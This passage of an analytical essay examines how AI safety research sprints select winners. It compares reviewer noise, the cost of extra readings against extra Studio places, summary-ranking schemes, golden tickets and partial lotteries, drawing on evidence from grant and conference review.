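The evidence for noise near a cut-off is strong. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a reanalysis of Australian grant scores, which found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

One reply is that a first filter only has to remove the weakest work, and judges can do that. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of the ICLR 2027 conference, the median accepted paper was at the 75th percentile of quality and the median rejected paper at the 38th. In the worked example with 216 entries, three judges per entry and a single-reviewer agreement (r) of 0.19, keeping the better-scoring half would retain about 12 of the 13 entries with the most merit.

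But Apart usually invites only the top 5 to 20% of entries to its Studio. At 5%, the invited entries would include about four of the best 13, and at 20% about nine. The reply correctly describes what a filter can do, but sprints use their scores for the much harder task of choosing this small group.

The later Studio stage can correct the first stage's mistakes only for overrated entries, because underrated ones never reach it. If an organiser invites 22 of the 216 entries, even a Studio with perfect judgment would miss about half of the best 13.

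Entering again improves a team's chances. An entry at the 90th percentile of merit has about a 28% chance of placing in the top 22, so a team that produced work this good at three sprints would have about a 63% chance of at least one invitation. But some unlucky teams will give up, as losing grant applicants do, and repeated attempts use up judges' time. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel that discussed some applications for the fourth or fifth time without reaching a funding decision.

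Applicants who narrowly win a grant go on to collect far more funding than those who narrowly miss, but the link between winning and later support is probably weaker for sprint prizes. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on an endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship can provide both a working relationship and an endorsement, which a $1,000 prize does not, so a lucky result probably leads to later support mostly through access to mentors, and less through the prize itself.

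It is also unclear how much the field loses from noisy judging. In the worked example, the entries that just missed were not much worse than the winners, so replacing some winners with near misses would do little harm. Evidence from grants gives this some support. Wang reports that when extra US government money briefly let one NIH institute fund 165 projects below its usual cutoff, their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects above it. Most of the loss falls on the unlucky teams. But if one or two entries in a sprint were worth far more than all the others, missing one of them would be a large loss for everyone.

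### Spending on judges or on places

Apart Research estimates that a new sprint costs about $12,500 and serves more than 300 people. It estimates an average cost of $1,000 per Studio place and $5,000 per Fellowship place. With 2.5 people per entry, a team costs $2,500 in the Studio and $12,500 in the Fellowship, so one Fellowship team costs about as much as a new sprint.

Suppose an organiser invites 22 teams to the Studio and 40% of their members continue to the Fellowship. The Studio would cost $55,000 and the Fellowship $110,000. The sprint would account for about 7% of the total cost, but its judges would decide who benefits from the rest.

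Most sprint judges are volunteers, but their time has value. If a reading takes half an hour and a judge's hour is worth $50 (both guesses), one reading costs $25. The table compares ways to spend more, starting from a baseline of three readings per entry and 22 invited teams.

| Extra spending | Extra cost | Teams invited | Best 13 entries among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Three more readings of every entry | $16,200 | 22 | 8.2 |
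| Three more readings of the top 72 entries | $5,400 | 22 | 8.1 |
| Six more Studio teams | $15,000 | 28 | 7.4 |
| 21 more Studio teams | $52,500 | 43 | 9.1 |

Rereading the top third of entries is the best value by a wide margin. It works almost as well as rereading everything, because few of the best entries fall outside the top third in the first round, and it costs less than half as much as one team's place in the Fellowship.

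Rereading every entry and inviting more teams are closer in value. If a reading cost $50, three more readings of every entry would cost as much as 13 more teams, and the two options would be about equal. The same would be true if an extra place cost half the average, which is plausible because Apart says that adding participants to an existing cohort costs much less than the average. Rereading only the top third would remain the better choice unless an extra place cost less than about $200 per person.

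These figures measure only how many of the best entries get through. They leave out what the other teams learn from the Studio and the chance it gives Apart to get to know them. They also don't account for any bias that all the judges share, which more readings wouldn't correct.

### Ranking summaries before reading reports

Arbuzov and colleagues take this idea much further in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. Under their scheme, an AI model drafts a summary of each conference paper in a fixed format, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, and the authors correct it. One author from each submission must rank sets of ten summaries from best to worst, which takes about an hour per set. Twenty different people rank each paper this way. Only the top 30% get three full reviews, which check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims. An optional AI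 check at the start rejects papers with basic errors.

In simulations, this process took 3.4 hours of expert time per paper, compared with 6 hours for three full reviews of every paper. It accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, up from 74%, and rerunning it reproduced 73% of the accepted list instead of 50%. A conference that only added ordinary reviews would need about 15 per paper to accept as many of those strong papers.

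Nobody has run the whole design, and its biggest assumption is that authors ranking summaries judge about as well as reviewers reading papers. Some evidence for this comes from the ALMA observatory, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as panel reviewers' independent scores had. In the simulations, the design still beat ordinary review when summary rankings were three times as noisy as full reviews.

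A sprint with 216 entries would need 432 sorting sessions, or two per team. The judges would then read 65 entries three times each, for 195 readings instead of 648. Many entrants are beginners, so their rankings would be noisier than those of conference authors. Even with an r of only 0.06, though, the average of 20 rankings would have a reliability of about 0.56, compared with 0.41 for three judges with an r of 0.19.

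That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but beginners may all be impressed by the same ambitious claims. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ordinary review in which reviewers shared a taste for polished presentation. The accepted list became easier to reproduce, but the share of strong papers that were accepted fell from 75% to 66%. A fixed summary format might remove some polish, but it could also favour projects that are easy to summarise. Entrants competing for the same prizes would also have a reason to rank rivals low. An organiser could reduce that incentive by having teams rank only entries in another track.

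About half of the simulated gain for the very best papers comes from selecting by average score, which requires no new review design. In the simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% was chosen for a spotlight or talk 66% of the time when senior reviewers took the highest average scores, up from 37% when they used their own judgment. A sprint could choose its honourable mentions by average score at no cost.

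### Discussion and published ranges

Having judges discuss every entry in pairs is a poor use of time. In the experiment with alignment researchers, 12 minutes of discussion per question did not increase overall agreement with the other pair, and each researcher could have scored two more proposals in that time. Discussion makes more sense when two judges' scores are far apart, since one of them may have misread the report.

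*Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking*, by Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2025), supports a similar division of work. They compared reviewers' individual scores with the decisions of consensus meetings for 1,006 proposals to a European Union training programme. The individual scores were poor predictors of the final decisions. The researchers suggest using these scores only to drop the weakest proposals, so that the meetings can spend more time on the rest.

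Publishing scores takes no judging time, but a bare ranking would make the results look more precise than they are. The Swiss National Science Foundation's statistical model instead gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks. Similarly, an entry ranked 13th of 216 in the worked example has only an even chance of truly ranking between about 14th and 67th. A reader who saw that range would know not to dismiss the entry ranked 20th.

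Publishing low scores might discourage beginners from entering again. An organiser could instead publish only that an entry was in the top tenth or top quarter, and send the full scores to the team. This wouldn't change who gets a Studio place, but it would give teams that narrowly missed one something to show a mentor or employer.

### Letting one enthusiastic judge decide

Some funders use "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 proposes trials. Proponents argue that averaging reviewers' scores favors work nobody objects to, so an unusual idea with one strong supporter loses.

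Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, comparing ways to choose additional papers if each year's conference had room for 10% more. Papers with the next-best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 11 points. Papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random draw from all the rejected papers.

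This is fairly good evidence against using a single high score as a substitute for a golden ticket, but weaker evidence against real golden tickets, because a reviewer who can use only one will choose carefully and may know something the scores don't reflect. Wang could also find later citations for only about 70% of the papers, and average citations are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason for having golden tickets.

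At a sprint, an enthusiastic judge can also offer to supervise the team. If good mentors are scarce, that offer may matter more than the judge's score. An organiser could let judges advance any entry they agree to mentor, and fill the other places by average score.

### Drawing lots

Noise alone doesn't justify a lottery. In the merit-plus-noise model, the entry with the higher average score always has the higher expected merit, even if only slightly, so drawing lots can't raise the average merit of the winners. A lottery needs some other benefit, such as less bias, less work or a wider range of applicants.

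*Research Funding*, by Fang and Casadevall (2016), proposed that reviewers identify the strongest applications and a lottery choose among them, partly to reduce bias. Several funders now use a partial lottery, but they put the draw at different points.

New Zealand's Health Research Council was an early adopter of lotteries, using them from 2013 to award grants for potentially transformative research. Reviewers read short anonymous applications and decide only whether each is viable and potentially transformative. A random draw then selects from those that pass. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a survey of 126 applicants in which 63% accepted a lottery for this kind of grant and 40% accepted one for other kinds. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has tried a version in which reviewers first fund the few proposals they all consider outstanding, then draw lots among the other strong ones.

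The British Academy has used a draw for its small research grants since 2022. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. The share of applications from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

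Awards rose about as much as applications did, so the change seems to come mostly from who applied, not from the draw. The comparison is also over time, with no control group. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out. In its 2025–26 round, 244 of more than 1,200 applications won grants. If 60% again passed the threshold, about one in three of the applications that passed won.

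A German foundation for innovation in higher education used a lottery to choose who could submit full proposals for peer review (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). In 2024, 6,033 applicants each sent a short outline. The foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals and funded 152. The researchers estimate that this cost 68% less than having everyone write full proposals and reviewers read them all. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to about 47%, but the comparison is with an earlier first-come, first-served system, not with ordinary review. Applicants were evenly split over whether they preferred the lottery or the conventional system, but most considered the conventional one fairer.

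Sprints couldn't save as much that way, because the German saving came mainly from people having to write fewer proposals, and sprint teams have already written their reports when judging begins. A lottery might make more sense for admission to a crowded hub.

At the Swiss National Science Foundation, a panel may draw lots only to break ties, when a proposal's range of plausible ranks crosses the funding line. In the worked example, with the ranges that Heyard and colleagues used, judges following this rule would accept about four entries outright and draw the other nine winners from about 67. The Foundation probably relies less on draws than this, because it funds a larger share of applications than a sprint gives prizes to.

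| How an organiser fills 13 places from 216 entries | Average merit of the winners |
|---|---|
| Highest average scores | 90th percentile |
| Top 6 outright, 7 drawn from the next 14 | 89th percentile |
| Swiss rule, about 4 outright and 9 drawn from 67 | 82nd percentile |
| 13 drawn from the best-scoring 60% | 66th percentile |
| 13 drawn from all entries | 50th percentile |

A narrow random draw has almost no downside and saves the staff from arguing about who should come 12th, but a wide one discards much of what the judges learned. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) raises a similar objection, that drawing from every proposal above a threshold can fund one while rejecting another that is clearly stronger.

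Other objections to lotteries don't depend on the numbers. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) reports philosophers of science arguing that a project's value depends partly on the methods and open questions it builds on, which experts can consider but a draw can't. Gigerenzer and colleagues also warn that lotteries may weaken public trust and frustrate researchers who want their merit recognised. Public trust matters less for a sprint funded by donations, but a team might still prefer to be rejected by a judge than by a draw.

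### Who gets read

Prizes also draw attention to projects, and the Studio draws more by having each team turn its report into a polished post. Nobody has published readership figures, but the posts probably attract far more readers than the original reports. Apart Research has also asked for about $80,000 for communications work in 2026, including promoting research outputs. The more an organiser spends on promoting the chosen work, the more the quality of the choice matters. A searchable public list of every entry, with its topic and code, would cost little and let readers find work the judges did not choose.

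The judges come from a small field, and many probably share views about which directions are worthwhile. Wang cites a study in which evaluators gave lower marks to work further from their own expertise. If sprint judges do the same, a team with an unfamiliar approach may lose repeatedly for the same reason, and entering again would help it less than the 63% calculated earlier suggests. Judges from neighbouring fields would make the panel's mistakes more varied but might also make the scores noisier.

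Organisers can also spread attention by reserving prizes for a region or track. When Apart split the winners by region at the Global South sprint, the split roughly matched where the high-scoring entries came from, so reserving places probably did little to lower the quality of the winners, unless some regional panels scored more harshly than others. Reserving places by track would also mean that judges don't have to rank a governance dataset against an interpretability experiment. However, a weak track would still get a winner, and readers may not realise that it faced easier competition.

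### Whose time runs out first

The cost comparison assumes that an organiser can buy more Studio places at the average price, which Apart may not have been able to do. Between December 2024 and November 2025, it supported 45 sprint participants in the Studio with about four full-time staff, and it said it was at capacity. Inviting 22 teams from one large sprint would bring in about 55 people, more than it supported in that whole period. Apart presents the limit as a funding problem and wants another $90,000 for a research project manager.

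MATS Research concluded from interviews that technical AI safety is mainly short of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, even if money is available, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but faced internal limits on headcount. MATS Research describes these findings as impressions, not measurements.

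The organiser of the Bogotá hub concluded instead that neither talent nor money was the limit. The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, not counting the organiser's unpaid work on nights and weekends, which began six weeks before the sprint. Afterwards, participants wanted to continue, but one part-time volunteer couldn't keep up with them.

All three have an interest in their answer, since Apart and the Bogotá organiser were asking for funding and MATS runs a mentoring programme. They may also all be right, because they describe different stages. A local group needs someone to keep people working between sprints, the Studio needs staff, and the Fellowship and the jobs after it need experienced researchers.

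If the main constraint is the number of experienced researchers, sending more teams into the Studio would mostly lengthen the queue for mentors, and choosing teams better would matter more. But the people best able to judge an entry's importance are often those same researchers. Rereading the top 72 entries three times would take 108 hours, about as long as supervising one fellow for four hours a week over six months. An organiser could save some of that time by asking less experienced judges to check the code and methods, so that senior researchers only judge importance.

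Some of the people MATS Research interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. The Studio already lasts about four weeks. They also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Apart could write one for every Studio participant, including those it doesn't invite to the Fellowship. Employers would rely on these evaluations only if they knew and trusted the person writing them, so this too would take experienced researchers' time.
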